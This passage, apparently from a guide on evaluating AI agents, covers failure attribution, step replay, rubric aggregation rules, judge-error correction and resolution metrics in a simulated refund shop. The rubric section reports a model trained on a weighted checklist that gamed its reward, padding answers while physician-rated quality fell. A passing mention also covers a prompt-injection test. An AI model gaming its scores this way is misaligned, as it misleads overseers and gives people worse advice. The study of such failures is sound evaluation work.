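Accuracy also depends on where in the run the error occurs. Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three systems. One of them, Magentic-One, uses a central planner to direct a fixed team of agents. In its runs, the judge found 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until much later, while a failed web search is obvious at once. Most of Magentic-One's failures began early, where the judge was least accurate. The other two systems showed no such pattern.

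Experts also disagree about which step caused a failure, and this limits how much an exact-match score can mean. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. The paper concludes that many failures have no single cause, and it ranks steps by how many experts marked them. Some of the disagreement may only reflect how readily each expert marked a step, since they weren't asked to choose the decisive one. Chen and colleagues asked their annotators for a single step, and the annotators agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent.

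### Naming the type of failure

A *failure taxonomy* is a list of the ways in which agents fail. The best known, MAST, has 14 types of failure, including faults in system design, coordination between agents, and checking. A type such as poor system design can describe a failure that no step caused. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that MAST now covers more than 1,600 runs and that faults in design and coordination do as much harm as the models' own errors.

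But a type of failure that is common in failed runs need not have caused them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that MAST's checking failures often occur in successful runs too. Their second example comes from a test of how agents respond to malicious instructions. Of the successful attacks, 84.9% reached the agent through an online service's response, but 84.6% of the test tasks had placed the attack there, so the high share doesn't show that these responses are a weak spot.

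Raters also find it hard to agree on the type of failure. In *BenchTrace* by Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), two LLM judges labeled failed attempts at six kinds of task. Their kappa for the type of failure, which measures agreement between two models rather than two people, ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 depending on the task. A human expert settled the important conflicts. Huang and colleagues attribute the lowest values to complicated lists of types, but the task with the longest list, 15 types, had a kappa of 0.53, while one with only six types had 0.30.

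Explaining a mistake correctly may matter more than locating it. Huang and colleagues showed agents a past failure and then tested whether they avoided a similar one. For mistakes confined to a single step, agents avoided the failure 48.5% of the time when their model had correctly found and explained the mistake, and 37.3% of the time otherwise. The rate implied by the published figures was about 21% when the model found the right step but explained the mistake incorrectly. Those failures may have been harder to avoid, but a step number without a reason probably won't help a developer much.

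### Replaying the run with a corrected step

A judge who reads a transcript can only guess what would have happened if the suspect step had been corrected. To test this with a replay, the evaluator restores the situation just before that step, replaces the agent's action with a corrected one, and lets the same agent continue.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, ran such tests in the simulated back office of an online shop, where agents issue refunds, send emails and correct stock records. Thirteen models each diagnosed 62 failed runs by naming one step and one replacement action. Canale and Soulis continued each run five times after the correction, and five times after a placebo, which was the agent's original action. The score is

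success rate after the correction − success rate after the placebo

The placebo is necessary because agents often recover by luck. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs from a random step and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo, although its lead over the other models could be due to chance.

In one of these runs, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and an automatic check rejected its work because the email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The models proposed several corrections.

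| Correction | Successes after correction | Successes after placebo | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a better email (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 34: look up a certain order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: change the amount of a refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

A successful replay with one step corrected shows that the repair works, but not that the step was the decisive error. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Correcting either step can make the run succeed, so the evaluator also has to test the earlier mistakes to find the decisive error.

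Replay results are noisy, too. If the true success rate is 50%, a rate from five continuations has a standard error of 22 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of 32 points, so the 20-point effect in the table could easily be luck. The diagnoses also vary. When Canale and Soulis asked GPT-6 Luna twice about the same runs, it named the same step 74% of the time. Between the two attempts, the effect of its corrections differed by an average of 21 points per run, but the average effect over all 62 runs changed by only 3.5 points.

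Testing one correction took ten continuations, so testing one at every step of an average failed run, which had 66 steps, would take 660. Having a judge propose a few steps and replaying only those requires fewer continuations. Chen and colleagues did this and raised accuracy in identifying the exact step only from 30.3% to 33.3%, perhaps because replay can't find a step that the judge never proposed.

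Shah's method doesn't require written corrections. It has the agent choose again at each step, many times, and selects the latest step at which this detectably improves the result. In the headphones case, choosing again at the policy decision fixes eight runs in ten, and choosing again at the payment fixes one in ten. With ten replays, the payment's effect is hard to tell from zero, so the method would select the policy decision. With several hundred, the effect would be clear and the method would select the payment, even though the number of replays should not change which step is identified as the cause.

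The restored situation also has to match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random. The restored runs differed from the original in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail, and saving it removed every difference. Comparing restored copies would not have revealed the fault, because the copies all agreed. The differences never changed the final result, but a fixed script chose the actions in this test, so their effect on a real agent is unknown.

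Some failures have no single repair. No model's correction worked for 5 of the 62 runs, and Canale and Soulis suspect that some failures combine several independent mistakes. Other failures have no stable cause. In 210 attempts at late-delivery tasks, a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, produced only three failures that recurred in most fresh attempts. When Canale and Soulis replayed those three runs without a correction, the replays still succeeded 60% to 80% of the time.

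### How many wrong labels a ranking can tolerate

Usually the shop doesn't need to settle a single case. It wants to know which cause to fix first, and scattered mistakes in the labels do less harm to such a ranking. Suppose a judge assigns each failure to one of the five units, is right with probability a, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other four units. A unit that causes a share p of the failures will then get an expected share of

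ap + (1 − a)(1 − p) / 4

If the judge is right a fraction a of the time, the measured gap between two units' shares of failures is a − (1 − a) / 4 times the true gap. The units stay in the same order as long as the judge is right more than 20% of the time, which is the rate it would achieve by guessing. For example, if policy decisions cause 30% of failures and payments cause 20%, the measured gap will be smaller than the true 10 percentage points, so the shop will need more cases to see it.

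| Correct labels | Expected gap, in points | Failures needed for the gap to equal two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.0 | 200 |
| 90% | 8.8 | 250 |
| 80% | 7.5 | 330 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 1,240 |

If the labeling mistakes are spread evenly, a company with well over a thousand failures can rank these two causes even when half the labels are wrong. The judge only has to find the right unit, not the exact step.

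Mistakes that lean in one direction are far more dangerous. Judges can miss early errors and notice late ones, as they did with Magentic-One, so they might blame the payment for a wrong policy decision. If this happens to one in six policy failures, policy and payments each end up with 25% of the labels. Only 5% of all labels are wrong, yet the two units are tied, and any further mistakes of this kind would rank payments first. Labeling more cases would only make the shop more confident in the wrong ranking.

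The shop should therefore measure which causes get mistaken for which, as well as how often. A refund specialist could check 50 failures from each unit and record the correct label for any that were mislabeled. If a fifth of the failures labeled "payment" turn out to be policy mistakes, the shop can move that share to "policy" before it ranks the causes. Replay is worth the expense when the specialist can't tell which label is correct, or when a single case matters by itself, such as a dispute with the payment tool's supplier over who should bear a loss.

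## Combining ratings of units into a task score

To measure how well the agent handled a particular case, rather than which unit fails most often, the shop needs an aggregation rule. This is a formula that combines the units' ratings into one score. In the table, vᵢ is the rating of unit i from 0 to 1, wᵢ is its weight, and k is the number of units.

| Rule | Formula | Assumption | Can a strength offset a weakness? |
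|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (v₁ + … + vₖ) / k | All units matter equally | Yes |
| Weighted sum | Σwᵢvᵢ / Σwᵢ | Somebody knows how much of one unit makes up for another | Yes |
| Minimum | Lowest vᵢ | The work is only as good as its worst unit | No |
| Product | v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ | Each weakness reduces the value of everything else | Partly, unless a unit scores 0 |
| Gates plus weighted sum | G × Σwᵢvᵢ / Σwᵢ, where G is 1 if every gate passes and 0 otherwise | Some failures make the rest worthless | Only among units that are not gates |
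| Tree of weighted criteria | Each branch scores the weighted average of its sub-branches | People can compare importance within small groups | Yes |
| Fitted weights | b₀ + Σbᵢvᵢ, with each b chosen to match overall ratings | The overall ratings are right on average | Yes |

With pass-or-fail ratings, the minimum and the product are the same, because one failure makes both zero. They differ on graded ratings. Five units rated 0.9 have a minimum of 0.9 and a product of 0.59. Raising one of them to 1.0 increases the product to 0.66 but leaves the minimum at 0.9.

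### Buying back a failure

Suppose the refund shop weights its five units 1, 1, 3, 3 and 2, in the order the agent does them, and treats the policy decision and the payment as gates. The table compares the headphones case with one where the agent correctly pays 80 dollars but tells the customer it paid 90.

| Rule | Headphones case (policy fails) | Wrong amount in the reply (reply fails) |
|---|---|---|
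| Mean | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Weighted sum | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Minimum or product | 0 | 0 |
| Gates plus weighted sum | 0 | 0.8 |

The mean and the minimum both give the two cases the same score. The weighted sum gives them different scores, but only slightly. It also equates errors that the shop may not consider equally bad. An agent that misreads the request and botches the reply loses 1 + 2 = 3 points, the same as one that gives away money against the policy.

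*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) calls the gains in a weighted sum "mutually compensatory", meaning that a gain on one item can make up for a loss on another. This does little harm in a report nobody acts on, but an agent trained on the score will learn to collect the easiest points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small language model to give medical advice, using a weighted sum of checklist items as the reward. The model's checklist score on a medical benchmark rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

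The incentive to name concrete items without analyzing them was visible before any training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and rescored them, adding such a mention raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Grouping the same criteria, so that a group earned its points only if every criterion in it was met, recovered a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Having the judge score the whole checklist at once recovered nearly 40%, so the experiment is stronger evidence against adding up points than for any particular replacement. An LLM judge, not clinicians, applied the physicians' criteria. The damage also depended on the subject, since two LLM judges preferred the trained models in writing and dialogue.

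### Gates

*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, uses the gate formula in the table. An attempt that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero, and any other attempt scores the weighted share of criteria it passes. Some criteria also have an automatic check, and a criterion fails if its check fails. The refund shop could add such a check for payments, using a program that compares the log with the decision.

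A gate suits a failure that makes the rest of the work useless. In a machining task from *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the agent's instructions for a cutting machine must pass a collision check before the part earns any points for its shape. The share of the surface within 0.3 mm of the target then determines 70% of the score, and the share within 2 mm determines the other 30%. Without the gate, instructions that drive the tool into the workpiece could score well for a nearly correct shape.

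Gates can also be less strict, allowing one essential criterion to be only partly met. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses graded ratings and sets the score to zero if any essential criterion gets less than 0.5, or if at least two essential criteria are only partly met.

As with all-pass verdicts, every extra gate gives the rater another chance to fail a faultless case by mistake. With two gates, a rater who is right 95% of the time on each would wrongly give zero to about 10% of faultless cases, if the errors are independent. The shop should reserve gates for units that it can check reliably and whose failure good work on other units could never make up for. The policy decision and the payment qualify, but courtesy doesn't, because raters disagree about it and a curt reply with the right refund is still worth something.

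### Trees of criteria

Averaging a long list of criteria can also give a unit more weight than anyone intended. If the shop splits its reply unit into four criteria and takes the mean of all eight ratings, the reply's share of the score rises from 20% to 50%. Arranging the criteria in a tree prevents this, because the reply branch keeps its 20% and each of its four criteria gets 5%.

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) built such trees in *PaperBench* to score AI agents that try to replicate machine-learning research. For each of 20 papers, they worked with one of its authors to divide the replication into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The trees end in a total of 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements. Each branch is weighted by its importance relative to the others under the same parent, regardless of difficulty, and the parent's score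 is the weighted average of theirs. A requirement's share of the final score is therefore the product of the weight shares along its path. For example, a requirement with half the weight in a branch that has a fifth of the total counts for 10%.

A score calculated from a tree of weights is still a weighted sum, so strengths in some parts can offset weaknesses in others. *PaperBench* gives partial credit for code that appears correct, even if the agent never runs it. This lets the score rise gradually as agents improve, but work that produces no result can also earn credit. For the model o1, the correlation between scores for code alone and scores on the full benchmark was only 0.48.

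A task score needs a rule for criteria that don't apply to every task. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) scores financial spreadsheets on 129 criteria, which finance experts weighted from 0.08% for the file type to 10.36% for the accuracy of the final calculation. If a criterion doesn't apply, its weight is divided among the others in its category, so the category's total weight doesn't change.

### Equal weights or fitted ones

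Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that the choice of weights often hardly matters. He compared three ways of predicting an outcome from several scores: experts weighing the scores in their heads, a formula weighting them equally, and a regression fitting the weights to past results. The table gives the correlation of each prediction with the actual outcome. For the regression, this was measured on data not used to fit the weights.

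| Prediction | Average judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from personality test scores | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time, and they beat the fitted weights in three of four comparisons, two of which used the same students. Dawes's explanation is that people know what to look for but are bad at adding it up. In one study he cites, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but the features did when a formula combined them.

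Moderate changes in the weights also change the ranking very little. If X and Y are unrelated and vary equally, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation is higher if X and Y tend to rise together. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the data. Dawes estimated that they need at least 15 to 20 cases per predictor to do better than equal weights. That is 75 to 100 cases for five refund units, but 600 to 800 for a list of 40 criteria.

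His argument has limits that matter at the refund desk:

- A higher rating has to be better whatever the other ratings are. A long explanation helps a customer whose refund the agent refuses and annoys one who just wants the money.
- The scores must not pull against each other. If quicker replies tend to be less accurate, the ranking depends heavily on the weights.
- With plenty of data, fitted weights can win clearly, as they did with the 861 psychiatric patients in the first row.
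- Dawes put all scores on a common scale by dividing each by its typical spread. A plain mean of passes and failures skips this step. With it, a failure in a unit that passes 98% of the time would count about twice as much as one in a unit that passes 90% of the time.

Dawes also measured success by correlation, reasoning that most decisions are about choosing the best of several options. That fits a shop choosing between two agents, but it fits less well when the shop must decide whether one refund was acceptable. A formula can rank cases well overall and still give 0.8 to a case that should get zero.

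Recent work on LLM judges finds mostly modest gains from unequal weights. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) had a language model compare criteria in pairs and derived weights from its answers. Scores using these weights matched people's preferences up to 5.79% better than equally weighted scores did. The benefit was much larger when the scores were used as a training reward, with the trained model's win rate on a chat benchmark improving by 41% instead of 14%. A language model may be wrong about which criteria matter in a specialized field, so the refund shop should ask its specialists.

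Weights can also reflect how far the shop trusts a rating. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) points out that equal weights treat verdicts on tone and format as equally reliable. A criterion's influence on the total may still differ from its assigned weight, because it also depends on the gap between the scores the judge gives good and bad work. Suppose an LLM judge gives good policy decisions an average of 0.95 and bad ones 0.05, but courteous replies 0.6 and rude ones 0.4. With equal weights, the policy decision moves the total 4.5 times as much as courtesy does. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, tried to correct this by stretching every criterion to the same gap. For one judge, the share of groups of answers ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because stretching a small gap also magnifies the errors in the scores.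 A small gap often means that the judge can't tell good work from bad on that criterion, in which case the criterion should have little influence on the total.

Finally, the shop can fit weights to its specialists' overall ratings of old cases. In five studies that Dawes reviewed, a formula fitted to judges' predictions was more accurate than the judges, presumably because it applied their policy more consistently. But equal weights were even more accurate in all five. A fitted formula also copies the raters' biases, so if specialists give higher overall ratings to friendly replies, courtesy will get a large weight. Fitted weights are therefore more useful for finding out what influences raters than for deciding what the shop should reward.

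### A thousand refund cases

Suppose the shop rates 1,000 refund cases and counts a case as a success only if all five units pass. A case "reaches" a unit if every earlier unit passed.

| Unit | Cases reaching it | First failures | Cases surviving it | Pass rate among cases reaching it | Successes gained if it never failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request | 1,000 | 30 | 970 | 97.0% | 24 |
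| Finding the order | 970 | 30 | 940 | 96.9% | 25 |
| Deciding under the policy | 940 | 94 | 846 | 90.0% | 87 |
| Issuing the refund | 846 | 17 | 829 | 98.0% | 16 |
| Telling the customer | 829 | 42 | 787 | 94.9% | 42 |

The mean of the five pass rates is about 95%, but only 78.7% of the cases succeed, because the success rate is the product of the pass rates and so is lower than any of them. The failures don't have to be independent for this calculation to hold, because each rate covers only the cases that passed everything before it.

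The policy unit has the most first failures, but perfecting it would not make all 94 of those cases succeed, because some would then fail at the payment or the reply. Of the 846 cases that passed the policy unit, 787 (93.0%) also passed the last two. At the same rate, about 87 of the 94 would succeed, raising the success rate to 87.4%.

That estimate assumes that the rescued cases would fail each of the last two units as often as the other cases. They may well be harder, for example because they involve several items bought on different dates. If they failed each of those units twice as often, the shop would gain about 81 successes. The shop can test the assumption by correcting the policy decision in a sample of these cases and letting the agent continue in a simulated shop.

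Perfecting all five units would fix all 213 failed cases, but the gains in the last column add up to only about 195 because some cases would fail two units and need both fixed.

First-failure counts make later units look more reliable than they are, because cases that fail earlier never reach them. Suppose a confusing new policy made the agent fail 500 of the 940 policy decisions. The reply would then be the first failure in about 22 cases instead of 42, even though the agent's replies were no better. The pass rate among cases that reach the reply would still be 94.9%. The shop needs the counts to see where it loses cases and the pass rates to see how reliable each unit is.

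The pass rate for replies excludes the 171 cases that had already failed. The agent still wrote replies in many of them, and those replies may be worse if the case was muddled. Since each unit has its own standard, the shop can rate these replies too and compare them with the replies in the other cases. The first failure in a case also may not be the decisive error, because the agent may have recovered from it.

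### Finished parts and finished tasks

Published results from OSWorld-Pro show that the choice of rule can reverse a ranking. Wang and colleagues report the share of subgoals that each model completed, which is a kind of mean, and the share of tasks in which it completed every subgoal, which is the minimum rule. The last two columns are calculated from these shares and the average of 9.2 subgoals per task.

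| Model | Subgoals completed | Tasks completed | Tasks expected if subgoals failed independently | Subgoals missed per unfinished task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.7% | 77.7% | 27% | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 75.7% | 24% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 93.1% | 74.8% | 52% | 2.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 54.9% | 32.1% | Under 1% | 6.1 |

GPT-5.6-Sol completed more subgoals than Claude Opus 5 but slightly fewer tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol completed 93.1% of its subgoals, and tasks had 9.2 subgoals on average. If each agent's subgoals all had the same chance of failing, independently of one another, GPT-5.6-Sol would have finished 0.931^9.2, or 52%, of its tasks, and Claude Opus 5 would have finished 24%. Accounting for the range in task length, from 2 to 27 subgoals, raises these predictions to roughly 55% and 30%. Both agents actually finished a far higher share of their tasks, so their failures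 must be concentrated in a minority of tasks.

Missing subgoals are likely to cluster in the same tasks, because each subgoal depends on earlier ones and a single failure can block everything after it. Claude Opus 5's missing subgoals are concentrated in fewer, worse failures than GPT-5.6-Sol's. On average, Claude Opus 5's unfinished tasks lacked more than half their subgoals, while GPT-5.6-Sol's lacked about a quarter. These averages are based on the assumption that unfinished tasks are of typical length. A person who finishes the agent's work by hand would prefer GPT-5.6-Sol's failures, but someone who can use only a complete file would find both models' failures equally useless.

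The two percentages are comparable only if they have the same basis. Both leave out subgoals that were impossible in the test environment. But Wang and colleagues don't say whether a subgoal that the agent never attempted counts as missed. If it doesn't, the subgoal percentage overstates how well agents that stop early perform.

The reversal is weak. The lead of 0.9 points on finished tasks is about three of the 305 tasks, with one run per model, so the two models are tied on that measure. The 7.5-point gap in subgoals is too large to dismiss this way, but GPT-5.6-Sol itself was the judge. Wang and colleagues play down the risk of favoritism because its ratings placed it below four other models on finished tasks. On subgoals, however, the three GPT-5.6 models took the top three places.

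The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric partly by its division into "mutually independent units", but sequential subgoals depend on each other. When units are dependent, a plain sum can give credit for work built on a mistake. In the headphones case, the payment earns its 3 points for carrying out a wrong decision. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes a graph of which criteria depend on which, and adjusts each score accordingly. The refund shop gets much of the same benefit from its policy gate, so it can leave the payment's rating unadjusted and use it for diagnosis.

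An overall score across many tasks also depends on whether the shop pools units or averages case scores. Suppose the agent passes all 5 units of a simple case and 9 of the 15 units of a case with three items. Pooling gives 14 out of 20, or 70%, while averaging the two case scores gives 80%. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) gives its 100 tasks equal weight in the average, although they have between 16 and 77 criteria each. Pooling would give the tasks with the most criteria the most weight. Averaging is the better choice if the shop cares about its customers equally.

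### Checking the parts against the outcome

If a team is rating the wrong units, no aggregation rule can reveal it. To find out, someone has to judge the outcome without seeing the unit ratings, then compare that judgment with the ratings.

| | Outcome good | Outcome bad |
|---|---|---|
| All units pass | The ratings agree | A unit is missing, or its standard is wrong |
| At least one unit fails | Luck, recovery or a needless requirement | The failed unit is a possible cause |

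The refund to a thief who has taken over a customer's account belongs in the top right cell because none of the five units covers identity. The outcome judge needs information about what the shop wanted. If it counted a five-star rating as a good outcome, the headphones case would go in the bottom left cell and look like a harmless mistake.

The right response to a case in the bottom left cell depends on its cause. If the agent approved a refund without checking the date and the customer happened to qualify, the agent was lucky, and the shop should keep the unit. If the agent made a mistake and corrected it before paying, the shop might record the recovery separately. If a unit keeps failing and outcomes are just as good as when it passes, the requirement may be unnecessary, unless a law or an auditor demands it. Rater errors can put a case in either cell where ratings and outcomes disagree,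 so a second rater should check those cases before the shop rewrites anything.

The shop can do this with samples, but the sample for the top row must be fairly large. If a specialist checks 100 of the 787 cases that passed every unit and finds no bad outcomes, the true rate could still be about 3%, or roughly 23 cases.

Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) automated a related check in *Prosa*, a benchmark of real Portuguese-language chats. They compared verdicts on 12,920 criteria across 16 models and removed about a third of the criteria, including those that all models passed or all failed, and those that the two best models failed but the worst one passed. Three LLM judges then ranked all 16 models identically, whereas they had agreed on the places of as few as 7 when each gave a single overall score. Most of the gain in agreement came from splitting the judgment into criteria,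 since the judges agreed on at least 14 places before any criteria were removed.

A refund shop shouldn't copy the filter blindly. A criterion that every agent passes, such as never revealing another customer's address, doesn't help rank agents, but it is still essential as a pass/fail requirement. The filter also treats the models' overall scores as correct, so it might discard a criterion as faulty when it exposes a real weakness in the best models. A separate judgment of outcomes avoids this circularity.

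### Parts first, whole last

A formula isn't the only way to get from parts to a whole. Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), propose that people rate the parts and then judge the whole themselves. Their *mediating assessments protocol* has three rules:

1. Choose a handful of important attributes in advance.
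2. Rate each one on its own evidence, without letting the ratings influence one another.
3. Discuss the overall decision only once all the ratings are on the table, unless a fact turns up that settles the matter.

The idea goes back to 1956, when Kahneman redesigned the Israeli army's interviews of recruits. Interviewers had been giving one overall rating, which predicted later success poorly. He had them score six traits, such as punctuality and sense of duty, and the simple average of those scores predicted success better than the old rating had. An intuitive rating that interviewers gave after scoring the traits was also useful, and combining it with the average worked best.

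Kahneman and his co-authors advise against fixed weights, partly because a formula of that kind leaves out how attributes interact. Instead of treating all attributes alike, they suggest assessing the make-or-break ones first, which is close to using a gate. They offer little evidence that the protocol works in business. One investment firm reported better decisions in a few cases, but measuring the effect would take years. The Hodgkin's disease study gives reason for doubt, because its doctors also coded the parts before judging the whole, and their overall ratings still predicted nothing.

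For routine refunds, a formula is cheaper and more consistent. The protocol suits unusual cases that the policy didn't foresee, such as a parcel delayed by a strike. A specialist would rate the five units, look at all the ratings together, and then decide whether the agent handled the case acceptably. The outcome rating in the cross-check has to come from someone else, because the specialist has just seen the unit ratings.

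## Connecting ratings to business metrics

The refund shop's success rate of 78.7% is the share of cases in which all five units passed. Its managers probably watch other figures: the share of cases resolved, the share transferred to staff, the number of customers who come back about the same problem (repeat contacts), and the cost per resolved case. Unit ratings can help explain why these figures change, but the shop first has to know what each figure measures.

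### What counts as resolved

Most customers never say whether an agent solved their problem, so companies infer it, often from silence. Intercom charges $0.99 per outcome for its customer-service agent Fin. One kind of outcome is a resolution, where the customer either confirms that Fin's last answer helped or leaves without asking for more. After 24 hours of silence, Intercom assumes that Fin resolved the problem. It also bills for a customer who leaves frustrated, unless Fin detects the frustration and brings in a person. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation, but if the customer phones or opens a new chat instead, the problem may still count as resolved.

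Fin's resolution count can also include problems that staff solved. If an employee joins after Fin has answered, and the customer hasn't asked for more help, Intercom still bills for a resolution. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a user called bosbeest objected that staff would hardly write in the same chat except to solve the customer's problem. Intercom replied that it had wrongly told an audience in May that an employee's reply would cancel the charge.

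Zendesk, which sells a competing agent, separates two kinds of resolution. In a contained resolution, the agent handles a meaningful request without human involvement or follow-up. A verified resolution also needs signals that the result was complete and satisfactory. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the published resolution rate counted only verified resolutions until May 18, 2026, and has counted both kinds since. If a company has 1,000 conversations, with 500 verified resolutions and 150 contained ones, this change raises its rate from 50% to 65% even though the agent's work is the same. Zendesk still bills only for the 500. It also recalculates up to two years of past figures, so the company's dashboard shows no jump, but its old reports no longer match the dashboard.

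According to Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions*, a conversation counts as resolved only when the agent gives a complete answer without handing off to staff and an LLM judge agrees that the agent resolved it. HubSpot charges $0.50 per resolved conversation and reports that its agent resolves 65% of them. A buyer can't compare that 65% with another vendor's rate without knowing how each defines a resolution. Zendesk acknowledges in *Automated resolution rate* that differing definitions can inflate results.

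The headphones case would probably count as resolved under all of these definitions, even though the refund was wrong. If the agent correctly refuses a refund, the customer is more likely to demand a person, and then the case doesn't count as resolved. An agent that grants wrong refunds can therefore have a higher resolution rate than one that correctly refuses them.

The shop's own figure depends just as much on the definition. Suppose 60 of its 1,000 customers ask for a person, and another 90 come back about the same refund within two weeks. The shop could truthfully report that the agent handled 94% of cases without a transfer, that it handled 85% without a transfer or a repeat contact, or that it got every unit right in 78.7%.

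### What each failure costs

An employee may sort out a misread request in two minutes, while a wrong payment may involve the bank. A count of failures doesn't reflect this difference, so the table gives each of the shop's first failures an invented average cost.

| Unit | First failures | Cost per failure | Total cost | Share of failures | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request | 30 | $4 | $120 | 14% | 3% |
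| Finding the order | 30 | $4 | $120 | 14% | 3% |
| Deciding under the policy | 94 | $25 | $2,350 | 44% | 62% |
| Issuing the refund | 17 | $40 | $680 | 8% | 18% |
| Telling the customer | 42 | $12 | $504 | 20% | 13% |

Payment errors are the rarest failure but the second most expensive. A shop that ranked its problems by frequency would fix them last.

These totals slightly overstate what a repair would save. If every policy decision were correct, about 7 of the 94 cases that now fail at that step would still fail later, at a cost of about $130, so that repair would save about $2,220 per thousand cases. Making every payment correct would save about $670. The shop should weigh these savings against the cost of each repair. If fixing the reply takes an afternoon and fixing the payment tool takes a month, it might well fix the reply first.

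Failure costs also change the cost per resolved case. At $1 per case, running the agent on 1,000 cases costs $1,000, or $1.06 for each of the 940 cases without a transfer. Dividing by the 787 cases that went right instead gives $1.27, and including the $3,774 in failure costs raises that to $6.07. An agent that costs twice as much to run but halves the cost of failures would therefore look better by the last figure, but worse by the first.

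The averages need care, especially for policy decisions. A wrong approval may cost the shop the full price, as with the 80-dollar headphones, while a wrong refusal costs almost nothing that month, but the customer may never return. If the shop leaves out lost customers, refusing an honest customer looks cheap, and anyone trying to reduce the total cost will make the agent refuse more.

When nobody can estimate what a failure costs in money, teams can rate its severity instead, though this is less precise. Salesforce's *Evaluate AI Agent Value* uses three levels: the system fails or invents something dangerous, the agent misses what the user wanted, or the answer is accurate but wordy or incomplete. In its example, a user asks an agent for stock levels, and the agent correctly says that it can't see them. That reply would pass a technical test but leave the user without an answer.

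### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

So far the 78.7% has been the true rate, but with thousands of cases a week the shop will have to rely on an LLM judge for most ratings. Suppose the judge passes 95% of good cases and 30% of bad ones. It will then report

0.95 × 0.787 + 0.30 × 0.213 = 0.812

or 81.2%. To work backwards from the reported rate, let θ be the true share of good cases, s the share of good cases that the judge passes, and f the share of bad cases that it passes. The reported rate p is

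p = sθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (s − f)θ

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

With the shop's numbers, this is (0.8116 − 0.30) / 0.65, or 0.787. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges.

The judge reports too high a pass rate when the true rate is below 85.7% and too low a rate when it is above. At 85.7%, the good cases it fails balance the bad ones it passes. The judge also understates every change in the true rate, so a 10-point improvement raises the reported rate by only 6.5 points.

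To find s and f, people have to rate a sample of cases that the judge has also rated. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, used 164 hand-labeled pairs to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs of items from different reviews. The sample adds uncertainty, and dividing by s − f magnifies it. If s − f were 0.2 instead of 0.65, a one-point error in the reported rate would become a five-point error in the corrected rate.

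The correction fails completely if the automatic check passes bad work at the same rate as good work. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) tested a deployed agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 generated conversations, the automatic check flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. A check that passes everything has both s and f equal to 1, so the formula divides zero by zero.

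The cause at the coffee brand was partly organizational. The judge noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these, 114 described faults in the shopping cart or in how the agent asked for confirmation. The judge had no category for such faults and scored 113 of them under "brand voice". The pass-or-fail check did not use the judge's scores. It depended only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules, so a better judge would not have changed the check's results until somebody connected the scores to it.

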